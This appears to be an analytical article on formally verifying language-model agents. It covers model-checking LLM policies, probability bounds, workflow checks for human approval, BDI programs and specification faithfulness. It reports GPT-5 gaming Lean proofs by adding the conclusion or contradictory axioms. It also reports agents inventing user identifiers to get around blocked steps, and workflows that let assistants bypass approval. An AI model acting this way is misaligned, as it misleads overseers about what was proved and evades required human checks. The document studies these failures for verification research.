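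Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of the instructions for the vehicle correctly. Among the correct formulas that the software supports, 97.27% led to a controller with at least one winning state, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula. Almost all the risk therefore lies in the translation. If a formula is wrong and the user doesn't notice the error in the English version, the result can be a controller that provably does the wrong thing. Bayat and colleagues have not yet tested how often users notice such errors.

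The translation score is low partly because the instructions were unusual. A program generated the formulas at random, and language models then worded them as instructions. The same language model scored 67.69% on the original sentences, which used placeholders instead of regions and actions, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.

A controller built this way may also satisfy the formula in an unwanted way. If the manager asks for C and the robot is allowed to refuse jobs, the program could produce a controller that keeps the robot idle forever. This satisfies C vacuously, because the battery never runs low in the formal model. The manager would have to add the formula G F accept, which requires the robot to keep taking jobs. If another robot can occupy the only charger forever, no controller can guarantee both formulas, and the program would report this. The manager would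 then know that the warehouse needs another charger or a rule for sharing the one it has.

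## When the language model itself makes the decisions

A controller built from a formula is a table of states and actions that a program can search, but many newer agents have no such table. Suppose the warehouse robot's software sends a language model the battery level and each new job, then follows the model's answer. The requirement G(low → ¬accept) still makes sense, but a model checker has nothing to search. The language model consists only of billions of numerical weights, without the plans that AJPF can explore in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program.

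Listing all its possible answers is infeasible too, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ different answers of 16 tokens. The language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so it may refuse a job today and accept the same job tomorrow. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that existing verifiers for neural networks expect one fixed output for each input.

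Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, somewhat like the explicit reasons in a BDI program, but the answer may not follow that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two language models on coding tasks and kept the cases in which the draft code was safe. In 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure.

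Engineers can ask the language model for its choice in every state that matters and check the result. They can also verify the program around it without assuming anything about the model's answers, or leave the decisions to a verified program and use the language model only to interpret messages.

### Markov decision processes and probability bounds

A robot on a slippery floor may occasionally break a requirement no matter how well it chooses its actions. The usual formal model for such cases is a *Markov decision process*, which has states, an initial state, labels and a set of actions. Each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities that add up to 1. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Fixing the policy leaves only the random transitions between states, which form a *Markov chain*.

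The requirement becomes a probability bound, written in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). For example, P≥0.8(¬hazard U charge) means that the robot has at least a 0.8 probability of reaching the charger without entering a hazard on the way.

Suppose the short route to the charger has three sections, and in each one the robot has a 0.1 chance of entering a hazard, such as the path of a forklift. The robot gets through all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so a policy that takes this route violates the requirement. A longer route has four sections, with a 0.05 chance of entering a hazard in each. The robot gets through all four with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, so a policy that takes the longer route satisfies the requirement.

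A probabilistic model checker such as Storm does this calculation for thousands of states, including loops. The result depends on the probabilities entered. If the real chance of a hazard on the long route is 0.06 per section, the chance of avoiding one on all four sections is only 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.781, and the route fails. Storm can also work with a range for each probability instead of a single number, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates.

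### Asking for a choice in every reachable state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that treats a language model as a policy and checks it with Storm. The user supplies the Markov decision process, the requirement, a prompt template and a parser for the answers. The tool then takes these steps:

1. It describes the initial state in a prompt, which ends with an instruction to answer with the name of an action only.
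2. It reads the action from the language model's answer. If the answer contains no valid action, it can use a default.
3. It adds the states to which this action can lead, and leaves out those that only other actions would reach.
4. It repeats the process for every state it has added, until no new ones appear.
5. It gives the finished Markov chain to Storm, which computes the probability in the requirement.

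The tool would query the language model for which of the two routes to take, and if it chose the long one, the short one would never enter the formal model. This keeps the formal model small, but the proof does not cover what the language model would do in states it never reached.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open-weight language models on three standard tasks. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes and slips sideways two times out of three. In Stock Market, a trader must not go bankrupt. They compared the language models with policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The table gives the probability of failure.

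| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is worse than it looks. Its policy reached only four states, with ten transitions, which is what happens if it always answers "UP" in the top row. The agent then slides back and forth along the edge, never falling in the water or reaching the goal. Checking a requirement such as P≥0.8(¬water U goal) would have revealed this.

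The zeros for Taxi need similarly careful interpretation. The prompt listed four directions but no action for picking up a passenger, so a taxi that never did any work could pass. DeepSeek-R1 also gave two invalid answers in this task. The proof therefore covers the language model together with its prompt, the parser and the tool's handling of invalid answers, and any of these may explain a pass.

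These language models are small and old, and Gross and colleagues did not tune the prompts, because they wanted to show that such a check is possible. The method also depends on three conditions that many real agents do not meet:

- **A fixed random seed.** The language model must always give the same answer to the same prompt. This is possible on one's own computer, but cloud services do not guarantee it, even at the setting that always selects the most likely token.
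- **No memory.** The prompt contains only the current state. If it also contained the last ten observations, each with 17 possible values, there could be 17¹⁰ different prompts, or about two trillion.
- **A small state space.** The largest formal model built from a language model's choices had 691 states. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours to produce one with 17 states, because it reasons before each answer.

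Gross later avoided the repeated queries in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* by having the language model write a small neural network that makes all the decisions. The network always gives the same answer for the same input and runs quickly, so Storm could check it on formal models with up to 16,496 states.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, both much newer than the language models in the first study, wrote 18 networks for versions of the same three tasks. All 18 achieved the best probability possible for any policy, including a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal on Frozen Lake. These results are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones because the prompts now included the formal model.

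Even a verified network may fail when the task changes slightly. Six of the networks controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs, and all six succeeded with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two had no chance of finishing the third job. The first verification could not have detected this because its formal model ended after the second job.

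### Bounds for random answers

When a language model samples its answers, verification must account for the probability of each choice instead of a single fixed answer. Gross and colleagues suggest that access to next-token probabilities might make this possible. BEAVER uses those probabilities to compute bounds for one prompt at a time.

One method builds a tree of the language model's possible answers, always extending the most likely unfinished one. A separate program checks whether each finished answer is acceptable. The total probability of the acceptable answers found so far is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. Adding the probability of the unfinished answers gives an upper bound.

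Suppose the robot's battery is low, and the language model refuses the job with probability 0.90 and accepts it with probability 0.06. The remaining 0.04 belongs to unfinished answers, so the probability of a refusal is between 0.90 and 0.94. If three such jobs arrive and the bounds are the same each time, the probability of three refusals is between 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.94³ ≈ 0.831. These bounds don't settle whether a requirement of 0.8 is met, so BEAVER would have to explore more of the tree.

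Wadhwa and colleagues tested five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable answer. For insecure code, BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. The answers had at most 32 tokens, enough to name an action but too few for most reasoning.

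The bounds are mathematically certain, but they hold only for the exact weights and prompt, and for ordinary random sampling. BEAVER requires full access to the token probabilities, so companies can use it on their own language models, but outsiders cannot use it through a service that doesn't provide this access.

### Verifying the workflow around the language model

Many software assistants follow a fixed workflow whose steps call a language model, use a tool such as email, or wait for a person's approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) verifies the order of these steps without analysing the language model. Wherever the model's answer determines the next step, the verifier follows every branch. A property that holds on all branches therefore holds whatever the model answers.

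Agentproof automatically extracts the workflow from agents built with four common frameworks. In one example, an assistant is meant to sort emails, draft replies and send them, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for ordinary emails to the sending step, so those replies would never be sent. Agentproof finds the dead end without running the assistant and shows the path that leads to it.

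It can also test whether a workflow lets the assistant bypass a person's approval. It removes all the approval steps and searches the remaining steps for a path to a sensitive action, such as deleting an account. If it finds one, the assistant can reach that action without approval.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. Five (28%) had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten (56%) broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so these figures do not measure how common such defects are in practice. The approval test was also simpler than the search for a bypass. It only checked whether the workflow included a person at all, so in the eight workflows that passed, the person might come after the risky step.

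Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events, and like any specification, these can be wrong. Its rule for approving software releases, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after the release, so a workflow that releases the software first and asks a person later satisfies it. As the paper describes it, the checker reports a violation only when a second release comes before the approval, so a single release that nobody ever approves would also pass. The tool did flag a missing review after a drafted email, so the code may be stricter than the description.

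The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial workflow with 5,000 steps, while the 18 test workflows had at most 12 steps. Following every branch can cause false alarms, because some branches may never be taken in practice.

The proof depends on extracting the workflow accurately. In one framework, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would presumably accept a step called `human_resources_lookup` as an approval step. The proof also no longer applies if the agent changes its own workflow while running. If one of the agent's tools can run any command, the language model could use that tool to release software without entering the release step.

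### Keeping the decisions in a verified program

The language model can also have the smaller job of turning people's messages into beliefs for a BDI program that makes the decisions. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, describes one such system, ChatBDI. When a user writes to an agent, a language model first classifies the message as information, a question or a request. ChatBDI then looks for the closest match among the terms the agent's program already uses. If nothing is close enough, the user sees a message saying the agent did not understand. Otherwise, the language model fills in the details and ChatBDI passes the result to the agent.

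Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot that its battery is nearly flat, and the language model should turn this into the belief `low`. The robot's program accepts a job only if the robot does not hold this belief. Engineers want to prove G(B low → ¬accept), where B is AJPF's belief operator.

The method Dennis and colleagues used for the robot in the rubble proves such properties for any input, because the model checker tries every combination of perceptions the program can receive. Two perceptions, `low` and `job`, give four combinations at each step, and ten would give 1,024, which is one reason these checks can be slow.

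Suppose the language model misreads the worker's message and reports that the battery is fine. The model checker has already tried that input, so the proof still holds. The robot does not believe that its battery is low, so it accepts the job and stops halfway down an aisle. Its decision was correct given its false belief, as it would be if a broken sensor had caused the error.

Engineers have to measure separately how often the language model misreads messages. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), which describes an agent for child helpline training, warns that language models are not explicitly trained to turn conversation into structured beliefs. It recommends using them alongside BDI rules, not as a replacement. If the language model misreads only 2% of low-battery messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

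Probabilistic model checking can include this error rate. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) automatically translates a BDI program into a Markov chain or a Markov decision process, with a probability for each perception. The paper does not involve language models, but an engineer could enter the rate of misread messages as one of these probabilities and compute how often the robot would accept a job on a low battery. The result would depend on the accuracy of that rate, and a rate measured on one group of workers may be wrong for another.

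A proof for any input also requires that the language model can supply only inputs the checker has tried. ChatBDI can pass on a request as a new goal, so the checker would have to try different goals as well as different beliefs. ChatBDI also adds plans to each agent so it can explain itself to users, and a proof about the original program does not cover those plans. For something as important as the battery, it is safer to take `low` from a sensor and prevent the language model from changing it.

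### What invalidates each proof

The approaches differ most in what an engineer can change without having to repeat the proof.

| Approach | What the proof covers | Scale so far | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in every reachable state | the probability of meeting the requirement with these choices | 691 states | a new language model, prompt, parser, seed or task |
| Check a network that the language model wrote | the probability of meeting the requirement with this network | 16,496 states | a change to the network or the task |
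| Bound the random answers | the probability of an acceptable answer to one prompt | answers of up to 32 tokens | new weights, a new prompt or a different sampling method |
| Verify the workflow | the order of the steps, whatever the language model writes | 5,000 steps | a changed workflow or a faulty extraction |
| Verify a BDI program | the decisions, given the beliefs | small programs, sometimes taking hours | a changed program or an input that the checker did not try |

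The difference is clearest when the language model is replaced. An engineer who asked it for a choice in every state has to repeat every query for the new version, and a cloud provider may change the language model without telling anyone. The proofs about the workflow and the BDI program remain valid because they never relied on the language model's answers. But if the new version misreads more messages, the robot will accept more jobs on a low battery, and the manager will get no warning from the proofs because they will still hold.

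## How a correct proof can support a wrong conclusion

A proof can also mislead when nothing has changed since someone checked it, because it may prove the wrong statement. A proof is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its assumptions, even if those assumptions don't match the original English. Programs check validity very reliably, so the open question is how often a valid proof starts from assumptions that don't match the English.

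### Assuming the conclusion

A language model that writes both the assumptions and the proof can always succeed by assuming whatever the proof needs. Suppose it has to prove that the warehouse robot eventually charges, but gets stuck because nothing guarantees a free charger. It could add "the robot eventually charges" as an axiom, and a proof checker would then accept a one-line proof.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) defines *formalization gaming* as errors in the formal text that let a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful text. The definition depends only on the outcome, so an error can count as gaming whether or not it was intentional.

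One study tested two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from premises written in English. It translated the premises into axioms for the proof checker Lean 4 and the conclusion into a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation. If it proved neither, it could answer "uncertain".

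In the one-pass design, the language model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under three sets of instructions:

- **Baseline:** it was free to choose the answer.
- **Directed:** it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once for "true" and once for "false". If the premises are consistent, faithful axioms allow at most one of the two proofs.
- **Nudged:** the same, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without the example of an honest failure.

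Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the files, and 94% to 98% of the definite answers in the baseline were right. When asked for the wrong answer, both language models mostly reported failure. Proofs of both "true" and "false" succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems in the larger test set, but most of these problems were themselves faulty. In one, James both works and does not work in the lab. Excluding the faulty problems left between 0 and 4.

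Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, attributed 29 of 124 wrong answers to unfaithful axioms. The hint may have had some effect, since the share was 17 of 49 with it and 12 of 75 without it. The judge also missed errors. In one problem, it accepted DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

### Separating the translation from the proof

Splitting the job into two stages may not prevent gaming. In the two-stage design, the language model first wrote the axioms and the theorem without a proof. It then received that text and the original English, and had to add a proof without changing anything else.

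GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge classified the other 105.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that creates a contradiction | 12 |
| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

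A contradiction is as useful to a stuck prover as the conclusion itself, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly after attempts without them failed. On the 73 problems where it added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without. The design may have encouraged this, since the second stage could not send a bad translation back for correction. On the larger test set, splitting the job into stages also lowered the share of GPT-5's definite answers that were right, from 94% in the one-pass baseline to 71%.

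DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its errors were in the first stage. In one example, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking a win in a city to a win at the Games held there, but the premises do not state one.

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last summer Olympics, so the premise and the theorem became identical. Its reasoning included the comment that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It correctly answered "true", and none of the study's automatic checks flagged the translation.

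Comparing the two stages reveals any assumption that someone adds after the first text is fixed, but not an error already in that text. For the warehouse robot, the comparison would reveal a new axiom that a charger always becomes free. But if the language model left out the possibility of an endless wait when it first wrote the formal model, the proof that the robot charges needs no extra axiom, so the two versions are identical.

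A conventional program can do this comparison, so engineers can reject altered texts automatically. *AuXSpec*, for example, uses a filter to check that a proof changes no definition and relies only on Lean's standard axioms. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the proofs and code, but people freeze the specifications after review and protect them from changes by the agents that implement them. Mistranslations in the first stage are harder to stop. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found that it had missed an error in six.

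### The AuXSpec audit

Researchers usually treat a benchmark's reference answers as correct. *AuXSpec* audited the reference answers in its own benchmark, which has 300 programming problems with specifications that language models wrote in Lean. Each specification describes the valid inputs and the correct outputs. It describes the outputs in two ways, one suited to proofs and one that a computer can run on test cases, and a theorem states that the two agree for every valid input.

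All 300 problems had passed their test cases and a review by language models. One of the developers then compared every part of each problem with its English description, without consulting a language model. This manual check and one later proof attempt confirmed errors in 22 problems (7.3%), some in the specifications and some in the accompanying programs.

The developers also traced how each of 14 known specification errors was found. Human review alone found nine. In those cases the theorem had already been proved, because both versions contained the same misunderstanding and therefore agreed. Another three were found by both review and proof attempts.

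The last two errors surfaced only during proof attempts. One came from missing brackets. The specification was meant to say that for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does, but Lean read it as (i < n → A) ↔ B, where ↔ means "exactly when". Under that reading every output is wrong, though the text looks right to a person. Since the reviewer caught only three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed, the 300 problems may well contain other undiscovered errors.

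In a separate check, two experts reviewed 100 specifications that AuXSpec's own trained language models had written and the automatic tests had accepted. Ten were wrong, although the agreement theorem held for 99.2% of the accepted specifications from the same language models. In all ten, the description of valid inputs allowed inputs that the problem excludes. This mistake is relatively harmless because a program proved correct for too many inputs is still correct for the permitted ones. It is more likely to make a correct program fail verification than to let an incorrect one pass.

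### Specifications copied from faulty programs

Engineers often want to verify an existing program that may contain bugs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this case with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 faulty. They gave a language model each program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program worked, and the model wrote a specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification.

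If the program is faulty, a faithful specification makes the proof fail. If the proof succeeds anyway, the specification is either *weak*, meaning it omits the requirement that the program violates, or *misled*, meaning it describes what the faulty program does. Suppose the warehouse robot's software refuses jobs only while the robot is charging. A language model given both this software and the manager's rule might write G(charge → ¬accept). The robot satisfies this formula but still takes jobs on a low battery.

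The last column of the table follows from the two columns of proved programs.

| Language model | Correct programs proved (of 500) | Faulty programs proved (of 903) | Faulty ones with a misled specification | Share of proved programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 47% |

In this collection, 36% of the programs are correct. Among those proved to meet a specification from GPT-5.4 mini, the share is still only 47%. All the figures in the last column would be higher if more of the programs in the collection were correct.

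Wang and colleagues classified specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. This may be an underestimate, particularly for GPT-5.5, because they classified specifications by running up to 40 test cases on each, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's unclassified. Their classifications also agreed only moderately with human labels (κ between 0.51 and 0.57). They turned off the language models' thinking mode, and the models might do better with it on.

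GPT-5.5 could verify 36.6% of correct programs when it saw only the code, compared with 25.2% when it also saw the requirement. One of these programs counts the cells in a diamond shape with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. The requirement defines each diamond by adding a border of cells to the previous one. With the requirement, GPT-5.5 wrote out that definition, and Frama-C could not prove that it matches the formula. Without the requirement, GPT-5.5 copied the formula from the program into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. That proof shows only that the program computes its own formula, not that the formula meets the requirement. Ranking such systems by proof rate therefore favours those that ignore the requirement.

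Wang and colleagues also tried having the language model consider the requirement alone, then make up to three rounds of repairs using feedback from the verifier and a language-model judge. Together, these steps raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after the first round and then got worse, possibly because further repairs made its specifications match the faulty code more closely.

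### What transfers to agents

These three studies used logic problems and short programs rather than agents, and none involved temporal logic. Their error rates could overestimate the rate for agents, because the manager's rule is much shorter than the specification of a contest program. They could also underestimate it, because contest problems state exactly what the program must do, whereas the manager's rule leaves unclear whether the robot may wait forever.

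The cause of the errors does carry over. Lean, Frama-C and model checkers such as NuSMV compare formal texts with each other, not with the English, so a second formal text based on the same misreading adds no protection. Suppose the manager meant C, but a language model interprets the rule as D and writes both an LTL formula and a monitoring program from that interpretation. A proof that the monitor enforces the formula will succeed, and a robot that waits forever will satisfy the formula and pass the monitor's checks.

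If a language model reads an agent's code before translating the agent's requirements, the code is also likely to mislead it into writing a wrong specification. Engineers can avoid this more easily for agents than for C programs. The specifications for C included details such as what stays true throughout a loop, which a language model can hardly write without seeing the code. To translate a requirement into an LTL formula, the model needs only the list of propositions, so engineers can withhold the robot's program until the manager has approved the formula.

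Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help. Wang and colleagues tested a version without the repair rounds in which the language model first reasoned about the requirement alone. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs barely changed, from 676 to 680, but the model was still given the faulty program before it wrote the final specification.

### A systematic review of language-model agents

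Direct evidence about agents is more limited. In May 2026, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and included 38 studies. They graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim's rating started at High and dropped one level, to Moderate, Low or Very Low, for each of four problems found in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and imprecision, for example because only one study supports the claim.

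Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low, meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The two rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time. Neither concerns whether a formula has the right meaning. The claim about meaning, that 24.8% to 34.2% of translated planning problems are correct, is rated Very Low and comes from the Planetarium benchmark alone.

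Another claim rated Very Low shows a different way to draw a wrong conclusion from a correct check. Even a correct proof that a monitor blocks every forbidden action would not show that the agent can still do its job. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They made up user identifiers to get around blocked steps and got stuck. The study used only two open-weight language models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

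The review has weaknesses, most of which Dantas and colleagues disclose. A single reviewer selected the studies and kept no record of individual exclusions. In September 2026, three of the review's authors screened 37 results from a repeated search. They agreed well (κ = 0.81) but found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, including PAT-Agent.

They also judged three of the 38 included studies, among them nl2spec and NL2LTL, to be outside the review's scope because these translate English in general and do not involve agents that make plans. Those three make up most of the evidence cited for the claim about well-formed LTL, so the claim's Moderate rating is only weak evidence about agents.

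The starting level was also generous, since GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that rule to lower every rating by one level, which would leave no claim above Low. A low rating is a good reason not to base a safety case on the 94% or the 24.8%, although it does not make a claim false.

### The case for a symbolic checker

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that neural networks should not solve certain problems without a *symbolic* checker, a conventional program that tests an answer against explicit rules. Accuracy is an average over many answers, but a person who relies on one answer needs to know whether that answer is right. If a network is right 99.9% of the time, its user still cannot tell from the network alone which answers are wrong.

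The argument applies when people can state strict rules, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. In the proposed system, a network generates a solution and a checker tests it. If the solution fails, the checker returns the specific conflicts and the network tries again. If it keeps failing, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer passes a sound check before it reaches the user, so no answer the user receives can break the stated rules, however unreliable the network is.

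The main evidence comes from Sudoku. A network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles similar to its training examples, but only 3.2% of a set that included puzzles with far fewer digits filled in. A later network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of that set using 4,096 samples per puzzle. GPT-5 solved 33% of another difficult set, which is weak evidence about current language models. The argument about single answers does not depend on any of these figures.

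The guarantee covers only the rules as someone has written them. Everyone agrees on the rules of Sudoku, but someone must first translate the manager's rule into a formula, and the error may occur in that translation instead. A finished Sudoku is also a single object to check, whereas an agent keeps acting and, if it is based on a language model, has no explicit model to check, as the joint statement *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) notes.

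*The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also favours combining the two technologies, but its example illustrates the objection. Three people need a day to meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. A language model turned this into constraints for the Z3 solver but left out that each person is busy on the other days. Z3 could then treat everyone as free on Monday, so Monday would pass every check, although only Tuesday works. A correction step added the missing constraints, without which a mandatory checker could have certified the wrong day.

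Kong and colleagues acknowledge such "formulation errors" and respond that a system should require every answer to go through the checker. This prevents a language model from skipping the check or ignoring its result, but it does not correct errors in the constraints. They describe the same problem in a system that reads Sudoku puzzles from images. Its solutions satisfy the rules 100% of the time for the digits it reads, but if it misreads a digit, any solution it returns is for a different puzzle.

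### Testing both positions against the figures

*AuXSpec* provides good evidence for using a checker. Across its 3,037 problems, attempts to prove the agreement theorem exposed errors in 31 that had passed both the test cases and the judging language models. The misplaced brackets had also passed a careful human review.

The evidence supports the objection at least as much. GPT-5 assumed the conclusion in 59 cases. Nine wrong AuXSpec specifications each had a proved theorem, and 33 faulty programs passed verification against specifications from GPT-5.5. A better checker would not have helped with the nine specifications or the 33 programs, because their proofs were valid. To catch the 59 cases, a checker would have had to compare the proof with the text fixed beforehand.

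Adding a checker can also make the verdicts less reliable. Wang and colleagues compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a language model describes in English what a program does at each step and then judges whether it meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. About 88% of the programs it accepted were therefore correct, compared with 79% of those verified against GPT-5.5's formal specifications in the full collection, which has almost the same proportion of correct programs. Similarly, GPT-5 judged plans more accurately without the model checker NuSMV.

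These results are consistent with Kong and colleagues, whose first condition is that people can state the rules. In both experiments a language model had to write new rules for every program or plan, and nobody reviewed them before the check. *ATA* (2025) similarly argues that a language model that formalises each new problem while the agent is running may invent facts or write statements that are true whatever happens. ATA therefore gives the agent a fixed knowledge base, which is verified before the agent uses it to assess any claim.

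A checker is therefore most useful when one specification governs many decisions. In 3% of AuXSpec's 300 problems, a proved theorem hid an error. Suppose the same share of specifications is wrong. An assistant that writes a new specification for each of 1,000 requests would get about 30 of them wrong, and hardly anyone would review all 1,000. If a warehouse uses one formula for 1,000 decisions, there is a 3% chance that the formula is wrong for all of them. But the manager can examine the formula closely, for instance with the three example traces, and any correction applies to every later decision.
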